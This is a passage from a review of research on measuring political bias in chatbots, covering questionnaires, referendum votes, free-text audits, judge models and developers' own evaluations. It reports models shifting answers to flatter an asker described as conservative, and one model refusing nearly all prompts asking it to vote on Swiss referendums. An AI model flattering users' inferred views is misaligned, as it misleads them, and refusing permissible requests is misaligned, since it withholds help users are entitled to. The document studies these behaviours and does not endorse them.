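where x is the respondent's answer and m is the politicians' average answer. The first two directions accounted for 66.8 percent of the variation among the politicians, and the first closely followed the usual left-right order of the parties. Barmettler then used the same weights to place the models. The origin of this space is the average member of parliament, who may be well to the left or right of the average voter.

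In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a model that predicts political scientists' ratings of parties from the parties' votes in parliament, then applied it to the votes of language models.

Agreement and projection can give different impressions of the same answers. On Smartvote, models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, but their average position was closest to two more central parties, the Green Liberals and The Centre. On Dutch parliamentary motions, the models in Chen and colleagues' study agreed most with left-wing parties, but the projection placed them between about 4 and 6 on an economic scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). Random error may partly explain the difference, since answering somewhat inconsistently moves a model towards the middle of a projected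 space.

### The usual finding

Questionnaires nearly always place chatbots left of centre. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three tests, ten times each. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 landed in the libertarian-left quarter. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was also economically left but slightly authoritarian. Including seven models from a separate experiment, 31 of 33 landed in that quarter. The six models in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* leaned left on the Political Compass and both sets of Pew items, though their answers shifted substantially when the prompt described the person asking as a conservative Republican.

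The "libertarian" part of the label is less well supported than the "left" part. Across the models Sakhawat and colleagues tested, economic scores from the three questionnaires had correlations above 0.9. But scores on the Political Compass's social axis barely correlated with SapplyValues' measure of attitudes to authority (0.03), and correlated strongly with its measure of cultural progressivism (0.72). A model that scores as "libertarian" on the compass may therefore give progressive answers about sex and religion without showing any particular opposition to state power.

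Grok 4 was a borderline case on economics, and an auditor who used only one of three tests could have put it on either side of the centre. It was slightly left of centre on the Political Compass (−0.44) but right of centre on SapplyValues (+1.50). On 8Values it scored 47.8 out of 100 for economic equality, just on the market side of the midpoint.

European tests give a similar overall result. In the Danish study mentioned earlier, University of Copenhagen researchers and a colleague from Aarhus tested models in February and March 2026, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Every model scored at or left of the centre on the news outlet Altinget's candidate test for the 2022 election, close to the Social Democratic Party and The Alternative, a green party.

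The Danish researchers then constructed fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots to recommend parties to these voters. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats, all right of centre, their first choice. A simple left lean would not explain why the chatbots recommended Liberal Alliance so often.

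Voting advice can even deviate to the right. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash advise 6,022 German survey respondents based on their policy preferences and priorities. They compared its advice with that of a standard proximity model, which matches each voter to the party with the closest positions, giving more weight to the issues the voter cares about. Gemini suggested the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the proximity model did, and hardly ever suggested the left-wing parties Die Linke and BSW. For most respondents, following Gemini's advice would still have improved the match between their views and their party's. A model's own questionnaire answers are evidently a poor guide to how it will advise other people.

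### Whether wording and format change the result

The best-known criticism of these tests is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024). They found that ten of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass on language models had forced the model to pick an option. When they tested ten models without the forcing instruction, Zephyr, an open model, and three of the four GPT versions never gave a valid answer. Even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 percent argued both sides and only 6 percent were outright refusals. A forced answer may therefore reveal a preference that the model would not normally express.

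Small changes in wording also changed the results. Röttger and colleagues rephrased the opening question in ten ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". This shifted the two models they tested, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass site's 2020 chart. Depending on the phrasing, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14. But both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter throughout.

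When the researchers asked for a short text, such as a blog post, and still required a clear stance, the answers changed again. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23, and neither switched the other way on any. Most changes on economic propositions were towards the right.

Sakhawat and colleagues seem to contradict this. They gave seven newer models the same questionnaires with ten opening phrases taken from Röttger and colleagues' work, and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from each source:

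η² = variation due to one factor / total variation

Depending on the axis, the model's identity accounted for 90.1 to 98.1 percent of the variation and the phrasing for 0.4 to 1.7 percent.

Both results can be correct, because the share of variance due to phrasing depends on how much the models differ. Suppose the models' average scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and changes in phrasing shift each model's score with a standard deviation of 0.25. Phrasing then accounts for 0.25² / (2² + 0.25²), or about 1.5 percent of the variance. Yet a model's highest and lowest scores across ten phrasings would typically differ by about three quarters of a point, which is enough to move a model like Grok 4 across the centre line.

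The calculation also counts a shift as an effect of phrasing only if the models share it. If a phrase moves one model left and another right, the effects cancel out and are counted in the unexplained remainder, which ranges from 1.5 to 8.2 percent. This happened in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, where asking how the model "perceives" a proposition put Mistral further left than asking for its "perspective", but put GPT-3.5 less far left than asking it to "state" its opinion. Contradictory answers to individual propositions can also cancel out in the total score.

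The models themselves may also have become more stable. Röttger and colleagues expected that more thorough training could have this effect, and Chen and colleagues found that the smaller models in their study changed their votes more often than the GPT models when the wording changed.

Sakhawat and colleagues changed only the opening phrase, always in English and with the same answer format, so their result is little evidence about the effect of larger changes. Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass to eight open-weight models, testing each with 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other features. The choice of language alone often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, also found that prompt phrasing could significantly change scores. The available evidence better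 supports comparing models under one fixed procedure than treating any model's exact coordinates as meaningful.

### A questionnaire against real referendums

Even a stable score may not predict what a model does on other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles and found no significant relationship between a model's questionnaire scores and its rating errors. But with only 26 models, they could have missed a moderate relationship, and one of their tests came fairly close to significance (p = 0.066).

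Barmettler made a more direct comparison, between Smartvote and Swiss referendums. The Smartvote part covers 66 models from 27 families. For the referendum part, Barmettler asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 federal proposals that Swiss voters had decided between March 2021 and March 2026. The models received the official voter information in German, French, Italian or Romansh, at three levels of detail. The main analysis uses the short summaries in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of these prompts, so that analysis covers eight models.

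For each model, Barmettler ranked the six main parties from left to right and correlated their positions with the model's agreement with them. On the referendums, agreement was the share of proposals on which the model's vote matched the party's official recommendation. With six parties and no ties, the formula for this rank correlation reduces to

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 35

where d is the difference between a party's two ranks. A value of −1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right, and +1 means that it rises with every step.

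| Eight models | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between party position and agreement | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Models with a significant correlation | 6 | 0 |
| Social Democrats compared with The Centre | Social Democrats ahead by 4 points | The Centre ahead by 22 points |

The difference between the two correlations was significant (p = 0.008), the smallest value this test can produce with eight models, and one that requires all eight to have shifted in the same direction. Five of the eight agreed most with The Centre, so the +0.34 doesn't mean that the models became right-wing. A correlation describes this pattern badly because agreement falls off on both sides. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether it would vote more like the left or the right (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55), although with eight models the analysis could have detected only a very strong relationship.

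Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles in the abstract but answer more cautiously about specific laws with costs. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large fit this explanation well, voting yes on only 3 and 8 of the 48 proposals, respectively. Grok rejected 91 percent of the proposals that would have made policy more progressive and 94 percent of those that would have made it more conservative. Left-wing parties recommended change more often than other parties, so a model that rejects nearly every proposal will agree with them less, even if it doesn't favor the right.

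This doesn't explain the results of the other six models, whose share of yes votes did not differ significantly from half. The contrast between abstract and concrete questions is also weak. One Smartvote question proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against, which the short referendum summaries did not. The two tests also differ in subject, answer scale and benchmark, which is politicians' own answers in one and party recommendations in the other. Any of these differences could have contributed to the shift.

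Memory of the results is another possible explanation for the shift towards the centre. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side on 97.9 percent of the proposals, many of which were probably in its training data along with their results. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but some models had only eight such votes. Barmettler also argues that remembering the results could not explain the shift, since it doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But if the winning side usually matched The Centre's recommendations, a model that recalled the results would look centrist.

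Chen and colleagues' study is evidence against a general rule that concrete decisions make models centrist. They had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, all from real parliaments. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, were mostly small and all older than Barmettler's, so the two studies' results could differ because of the models, the countries or the kind of proposal. Chen and colleagues also found that several models became less likely to support a motion when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party, even though the text was identical.

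Barmettler's language comparison is easier to interpret because the proposals were the same in every language. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 percent of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only 50 percent and Llama 4 Maverick on 58.3 percent. Llama answered yes on 94 percent of the proposals in Italian and 54 percent in French. Mistral's share of yes answers was 17 percent in German and 82 percent in Romansh, although it refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions. These differences did not match the actual voting divide between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland.

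Neither the developer's country (p = 0.87) nor whether the model was open or closed made a detectable difference on Smartvote. The leading models of 19 families agreed with each other more (92.3 percent on average) than politicians within a single Swiss party did (88.6 percent). Barmettler tested the models only in German and on Swiss issues, so Chinese and American models could still differ in other languages or on subjects such as Taiwan.

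### What it means to say that a chatbot "is" left-wing

Calling a person left-wing implies a prediction about how they will answer other questions and probably how they will vote. Questionnaire results don't yet justify such a prediction for a chatbot. They do support narrower statements, such as "when asked in German, these models gave Smartvote answers closer to those of the Social Democrats than to those of the Swiss People's Party". Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the setting tested and choosing settings that resemble how people use the model.

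Even so, the left lean has appeared on several questionnaires, in several countries, and on Chen and colleagues' parliamentary votes. Someone who uses a model to fill in surveys or summarize public opinion has good reason to worry about it. But a company that wants to know whether its assistant will favor one side when drafting a speech would learn little from a Political Compass score.

An auditor who uses a questionnaire can make the result easier to judge by also scoring three artificial respondents: one that always says yes, one that always says no and one that answers at random. If the respondent that rejects every Swiss proposal shows much the same pattern of agreement with the parties as Grok, then Grok's score is evidence that it tends to say no, and the auditor has no grounds to call it centrist.

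## Scoring free-text answers: coders, judge models and ordinary readers

People usually ask a chatbot to explain an issue or draft a text, not to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". In free text it can present both sides, which a forced-choice questionnaire doesn't allow. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) therefore suggests that the left lean on questionnaires may be an artifact of their format. Its evidence comes from a single model, which wrote balanced answers to all 84 open prompts. This is weak support for a general claim, and other audits have found a left lean in free text too.

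An audit of free text starts with realistic tasks. *IssueBench* (Röttger et al., 2025) combines 3,916 writing tasks, drawn from real conversations with chatbots, with 212 issues in three framings, for about 2.5 million prompts. The auditor then collects several answers to each task, or one answer to each of many versions of it. Human coders, a judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) or members of the public give each answer a code, which is a label such as "only left-leaning arguments" or "both sides". Finally, the auditor checks whether different scorers agree.

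Raw agreement can mislead when one label is very common. Suppose two coders each label 80 percent of a chatbot's answers as left-only, 17 percent as two-sided and 3 percent as right-only. If they handed out these labels at random, they would still agree on 0.80² + 0.17² + 0.03², or 67 percent, of the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

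Observed agreement of 72 percent would give a kappa of only 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

### Ordinary readers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford had members of the public score chatbots' answers. They put 30 political questions, on topics including school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each. They compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had produced them. According to Grimmer in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, participants said whether one answer, both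 or neither was biased, and in which direction.

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. The average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

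Fox Business reports scores for two models, where a negative score means a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and readers saw a Democratic slant on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and readers saw a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and no slant on 21.

The researchers then gave the models a one-line instruction to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words like "complex" and "balance", and readers found them less slanted and of higher quality. The change was largest among Republicans. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better arguments and how much from cautious vocabulary.

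Ratings like these measure how an answer comes across. Hall acknowledges that a correct answer may look slanted and a wrong one neutral. Readers may also rate an answer as free of slant because it contains almost nothing.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of empty answers by asking readers whether they approve of an answer. They group readers by their position on the issue instead of by party. They rule out any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The most neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval, from 0 to 1. Suppose answer A scores 0.80 with one side and 0.50 with the other, B scores 0.65 with both, and C scores 0.40 with both. C is balanced, but it is ruled out because both sides prefer B. B is more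 neutral than A because its gap is 0 and A's is 0.30.

In the study itself, 7,434 Americans rated 1,600 answers to 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts on 20 issues. On average, the liberal side approved of the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than the conservative side did, but this was not true of Grok's. The researchers also had GPT write answers with one short paragraph for each side. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percent on average. Readers approved of them less than of answers that took their own side, but by under 10 percent on average. This is encouraging for developers who fear that balance will drive away partisan users, though rating an answer in a survey is different from choosing a chatbot.

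### The Washington Post test

Schaul modelled the Washington Post test of June 2026 on the work of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, but coded every answer alone instead of recruiting readers. The test put 30 questions to each of six models through their APIs. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent, Gab's Arya in 50 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7 percent and gave both sides in the other 93 percent.

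With 30 questions, each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the gap between GPT and DeepSeek is only three answers. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) adds that Grok gave only right-leaning arguments in 33 percent of its answers. That means 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones. If each of those 22 answers were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least this uneven would occur more than 80 percent of the time. The test therefore provides almost no evidence that Grok leans left overall. The evidence that Arya leans left is stronger, because it gave 15 left-only answers. The Decoder's statement that Arya gave left-leaning arguments "twelve times more often" than right-leaning ones probably means 12 more answers, because no whole number of right-only answers would produce that ratio.

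The test's most controversial feature is its system prompt, which contained instructions to "Write no more than 30 words" and to write at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 that removes these instructions step by step.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
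|---|---|---|
| Washington Post result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

With the original prompt, the replication produced results similar to Schaul's, including 38.0 percent for Claude. The last row leaves out questions on which fewer than 30 percent of Democrats favor the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30 percent of Republicans favor the right-leaning one. One of these is whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. Dropping it is reasonable, since rejecting conquest is hardly a left-wing position. But the author chose the exclusion rule, which removed about a third of the questions, after the Post had published its results.

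The word limit accounts for much of the one-sidedness in the Post test, but not for its direction. A model with no lean would have given right-only answers about as often as left-only ones, while GPT gave 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer. Balance was still possible within the limit, as Gemini's 93 percent shows. A 30-word limit works somewhat like a forced-choice questionnaire, showing what a model puts first when it has little space.

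Counting the sides in an answer can also miss a preference between them. When the author had judge models rescore the answers in the last row, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's. Yet 81.1 percent of GPT-5.5's answers had included arguments from both sides. GPT-5.5 scored further left than Claude under every condition and both scoring rules.

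Relying on a single coder was a smaller problem than the word limit. The replication's main judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched 178 of Schaul's 180 labels. The second judge, Claude Fable 5, matched about 85 percent of Sol's labels on the replication's own answers. They disagreed mostly on answers written without the word limit, where Fable counted a brief, skeptical mention of a right-leaning idea as covering both sides. Longer answers are closer to normal use but harder to code consistently.

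Another limitation is that both tests used the API. The 80 percent is for GPT-5.5 under Schaul's system prompt, and the replication's 34 percent is for the model without any instructions, so neither figure is a finding about the ChatGPT app.

### The Swedish writing tasks

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, describe the method behind the Chalmers result that five of six models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. They took 97 of their 107 issues from three Swedish voting-advice tools and translated 77 IssueBench tasks, including speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions. They combined every issue with every task in neutral, positive and negative versions. They sent each prompt once, with no conversation history, and allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words.

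A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave each text one of five labels from "only pro" to "only con", or marked it as a refusal. Refusals made up less than 1 percent. The researchers then calculated each model's position on an issue:

position = (2a + b − d − 2e) / (a + b + c + d + e)

Here a to e are the numbers of texts with each label, from only pro (a) to only con (e). On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 only-pro texts, 1 mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con, so its score is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74 = −0.46.

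With neutral prompts, GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok wrote mostly only-pro texts on 50 issues and DeepSeek on 38. "Pro" means agreeing with the proposal, whether it is left-wing or right-wing. When asked for a text against a proposal, every model complied at least 97 percent of the time.

The researchers coded each party's position on the 97 issues as −2, −1, +1 or +2, then averaged its distance from each model's position. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, with average distances of 1.45 to 1.52, though the centre-right Moderates were almost as close to Grok. After correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

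These distances are weak evidence that the models are centrist. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, and its distance from a party would equal the average strength of that party's answers. It would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest answers, wherever that party stood on the political spectrum.

The wording of the prompts may also have affected the results. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which requests only one side. If other neutral prompts were worded this way, the supportive texts partly reflect models following instructions. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although people who want one of these usually oppose the other.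 A model that went along with proposals from both left and right would end up near the middle.

The finding about Grok is more reliable because all six models received the same prompts. Grok was more conservative than the others on the third legal gender, where it scored −0.46, and on repealing the act, where it scored +1.92. It also scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03.

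Grok was also more supportive of banning burqas in public, imprisoning children and deporting foreigners for minor offences. These results alone could reflect either conservative leanings or a habit of supporting proposals, because all three proposals are conservative as worded and Grok wrote one-sided supportive texts more often than any other model. That habit cannot explain its opposition to a third legal gender. Grok was further from the Left Party and the Greens than any other model, and closer to the Moderates and the nationalist Sweden Democrats.

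### Political roleplay

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 roleplay scenarios with rising pressure to take a stance. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings. The model first describes its thoughts and feelings, then weighs a privacy group's request to sue, and then states what is non-negotiable. Finally, after the system falsely flags it, the model justifies what it has sacrificed. Models committed themselves more strongly in these scenarios than when asked directly about the same topics (4.47 compared with 3.08 on a scale from 0 to 5).

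Three judge models scored each answer from 0 to 20 on ten traits. The overall score is the sum of weight × (trait score − 10), with positive weights for supposedly left-wing traits and negative weights for right-wing ones, so it runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between about +25 and +39, and Grok averaged −7.8. Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios that its average was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.27). The paper also gives two other overall scores for Grok, −17.8 and −22.7, without explaining why they differ.

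Two of the ten traits describe a manner of arguing more than a political value. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as left-wing and "moral certainty" as right-wing, so a model that weighs both sides carefully gets a more left-wing score. In the breakdown by trait, leaving out these two changes Grok's score from −17.8 to about −10 and Claude's from +27.6 to about +21. Grok remains on the right and Claude on the left, but over 40 percent of Grok's right-wing score comes from its manner of arguing.

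The judges' scores for three control texts point to the same problem. On average, the judges scored a clearly left-leaning text +50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one +15.5. If +15.5 is the true centre, the seven models still lean left, but by 9 to 23 points, and Grok leans right by 23. This correction is rough because one balanced text is not enough to establish the centre.

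PoliticsBench doesn't support a ranking of the seven left-leaning models, because Claude has the lowest average of the seven in the main results but the highest overall score in the breakdown by trait.

### Checking a judge model

The three PoliticsBench judges agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, but they placed a balanced text well to the left. An error shared by all the judges doesn't lower their agreement, so it can be found only by testing them on texts of known slant or comparing their scores with those of human readers.

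The errors may also be uneven. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models rate news articles, the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they identified 19.2 percent of far-left articles but only 2.0 percent of far-right ones. If a judge wrongly labelled 20 percent of balanced answers as left-leaning and 5 percent as right-leaning, a chatbot that gave only balanced answers would appear to lean left by 15 percentage points. Collecting more answers would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

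Grimmer and Hall found that models could write more neutral answers when told to, but could not judge slant the way the study's American readers did. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall raises this as an objection to the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic score with their own models.

Other validation results are mixed. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had three judge models score almost 23,000 answers. Pairs of judges agreed on whether an answer was for, neutral or against 61 to 72 percent of the time. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score of three judge models had a correlation of 0.63 with the average rating of three people on 100 answers, so the judges' scores accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in the human ratings. The researchers chose the condition in which their judges disagreed most, so the judges may match people better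 on easier answers. Judges this noisy can still detect a large difference between two chatbots over thousands of answers, but their label for any single answer is unreliable.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), which covers international conflicts, sets a better example for audits. Its main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored no models from its own developer, Anthropic. The researchers repeated the scoring with a judge from another company, masked the countries' names in some of the answers, and had two people rate 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores. The two judges ranked the models consistently, and masking the names had only a minor effect.

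In the Swedish study, Bruinsma and colleagues have set aside 540 texts for two human coders to check the judge model, but the coding is not complete. One of the six models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also comes from the same family as the judge. An auditor could have coders of different political views label a few hundred texts, then check the judge's error rate separately for left-leaning, balanced and right-leaning texts, because an overall accuracy figure would not show whether the errors favor one side.

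### Which comparisons between developers hold up

The studies disagree partly because their rules score the same text differently. An essay that presents both sides evenly would count as "both" in the Post test and as 0 in the Swedish study, while the PoliticsBench judges would probably rate it as left-leaning. The task and the length of the answer also affect the results. In the replication of the Post test, removing the system prompt cut GPT-5.5's left-only answers to the same questions by more than half.

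The country probably matters too, because Sweden's political middle is further left than the American one. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in the American IssueBench study, which used a similar method, all models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. But the two studies used different issues and models, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference is due to the country.

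| Developer | Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025 | Washington Post, June 2026 | Bruinsma and colleagues | Stray and colleagues | Khetan and Khetan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most left-slanted | 80% left-only | Mostly neutral texts | Liberal lean | Left (+29) |
| Google | Near neutral | 7% left-only | Close to Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral | Liberal lean | Left (+28) |
| Anthropic | Left-slanted | 43% left-only | Close to Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral | Liberal lean | Left (+25) |
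| DeepSeek | Near neutral | 70% left-only | Close to Claude, Gemini and Mistral | Not tested | Left (+37) |
| xAI | Second most left-slanted | 40% left-only, 33% right-only | More conservative on migration, crime and gender | No liberal lean | Right (−8, not significant) |

Grok was to the right of the other developers' main models in 2026, and of the comparisons between models, this one is the most consistent across methods. It holds for short answers, long Swedish texts, roleplay and readers' approval. The company Forum AI found a similar pattern when it asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aligned with the left, while Grok's tilted mainly to the right.

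This comparison doesn't extend back to 2025, when American readers rated xAI's models among the most left-slanted. Stray and colleagues found that Grok leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others, so being to the right of the other models doesn't make it right-wing on every subject.

The evidence that Gemini is neutral is more mixed. It was the most balanced model in the two studies that asked short, direct policy questions, but it leaned left in roleplay and won more approval from liberals. This may be partly because the studies tested four different Gemini models, including two smaller Flash versions.

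GPT's position relative to Claude depends on the task. GPT was further left on direct American questions, including in every condition of the replication. In roleplay, the difference was too small to be meaningful, and in Swedish writing tasks GPT stood out for writing neutral texts. A buyer who needs a drafting tool could reasonably give the Swedish result more weight than the Post's 80 percent figure, though only for a similar version of GPT and similar tasks.

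DeepSeek's ranking is not consistent across tests. American readers rated its models as close to neutral in 2025, but in the Post test its V4 Pro gave one-sided left-leaning answers almost as often as GPT-5.5. In Swedish, V4 Pro was close to Claude and Gemini.

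## Developers' own tests of political bias

Developers can test a model before its release, which outside auditors usually cannot do, and they can also sample real conversations. Within five weeks of each other in the autumn of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published their methods for measuring political bias. Both were under pressure from the Trump administration, which had issued an executive order in July against "woke" AI in government. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) notes that it was unclear how companies could comply. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign.

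### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI took the topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. For each topic, it wrote a neutral question, mildly slanted liberal and conservative versions, and emotionally charged liberal and conservative versions. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version mentions "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded".

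A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, looked for five kinds of bias in each answer.

| Kind of bias | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond correcting facts |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the slant of the question |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasizing one side when the user did not ask for only one |
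| Political refusal | Declining to answer without a valid reason |

The judge then gave the answer an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). The rubric is strict enough that even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score 0. Among the older models, the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that the two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount, mostly in the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation.

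Charged liberal questions biased the models' answers more than charged conservative ones did. This could mean that the models are more likely to go along with liberals, but the questions also differ. Curmudgucation's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?* argues that adding bias to a question changes the question, and OpenAI's examples support this. The neutral question on family values is "Are young moms happy?", while the charged liberal one is about why conservatives use family values to strip women of their rights. Good answers to the two questions would have little in common, so a difference in their scores can't be attributed to the slant alone.

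OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and code. The estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1 percent of political responses if those made up 1 percent of the total, and in up to 10 percent if they made up 0.1 percent. OpenAI does not report what share of its traffic is political or what score it counted as biased, so the figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles political questions. OpenAI also excluded answers that rely on web search from the evaluation.

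### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's method compares a model's answers to two prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing sides, instead of grading each answer separately. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 such pairs, which cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, analysis and funny stories. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens it.

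Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation released with the code, explains the scoring. The judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both essays and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". For arguments, it considers the evidence and how persuasive the writing is. The program counts the pair as even-handed if the probability the judge assigned to "similarly helpful" exceeds 0.5.

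The judge also rates each essay separately on two five-point scales, one for refusal and one for hedging, meaning counterarguments, caveats and expressions of uncertainty. For each scale, the program adds the probabilities of the top two ratings, then averages the sums for the two essays. Suppose the judge's probabilities for the healthcare essays are as follows.

| Measure | Essay for the law | Essay against it | Pair | Result at the 0.5 threshold |
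|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Similarly helpful" | – | – | 0.62 | Even-handed |
| Refusal (rating of 4 or 5) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | No refusal |
| Opposing perspectives (hedging rating of 4 or 5) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Not counted |

In this example, the essay against the law is full of caveats and the essay for it has almost none. The program averages the two hedging scores, which hides this familiar form of political bias. The test would catch it only if the caveats made the judge prefer the first essay. The threshold can also work against a model when the judge's most likely verdict is a tie. For example, the pair would fail if the probabilities were 0.45 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.48 for "similarly helpful".

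Anthropic tested two of its own models and four from other companies.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Opposing perspectives | Refusals | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% | Yes |

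Anthropic describes the top four scores as similar. The differences look larger when failures are counted, since a score of 94 percent means about 81 uneven pairs and 97 percent means about 40. But Anthropic warns that scores can vary between runs by more than the reported margins of error, so the order of the top four is uncertain.

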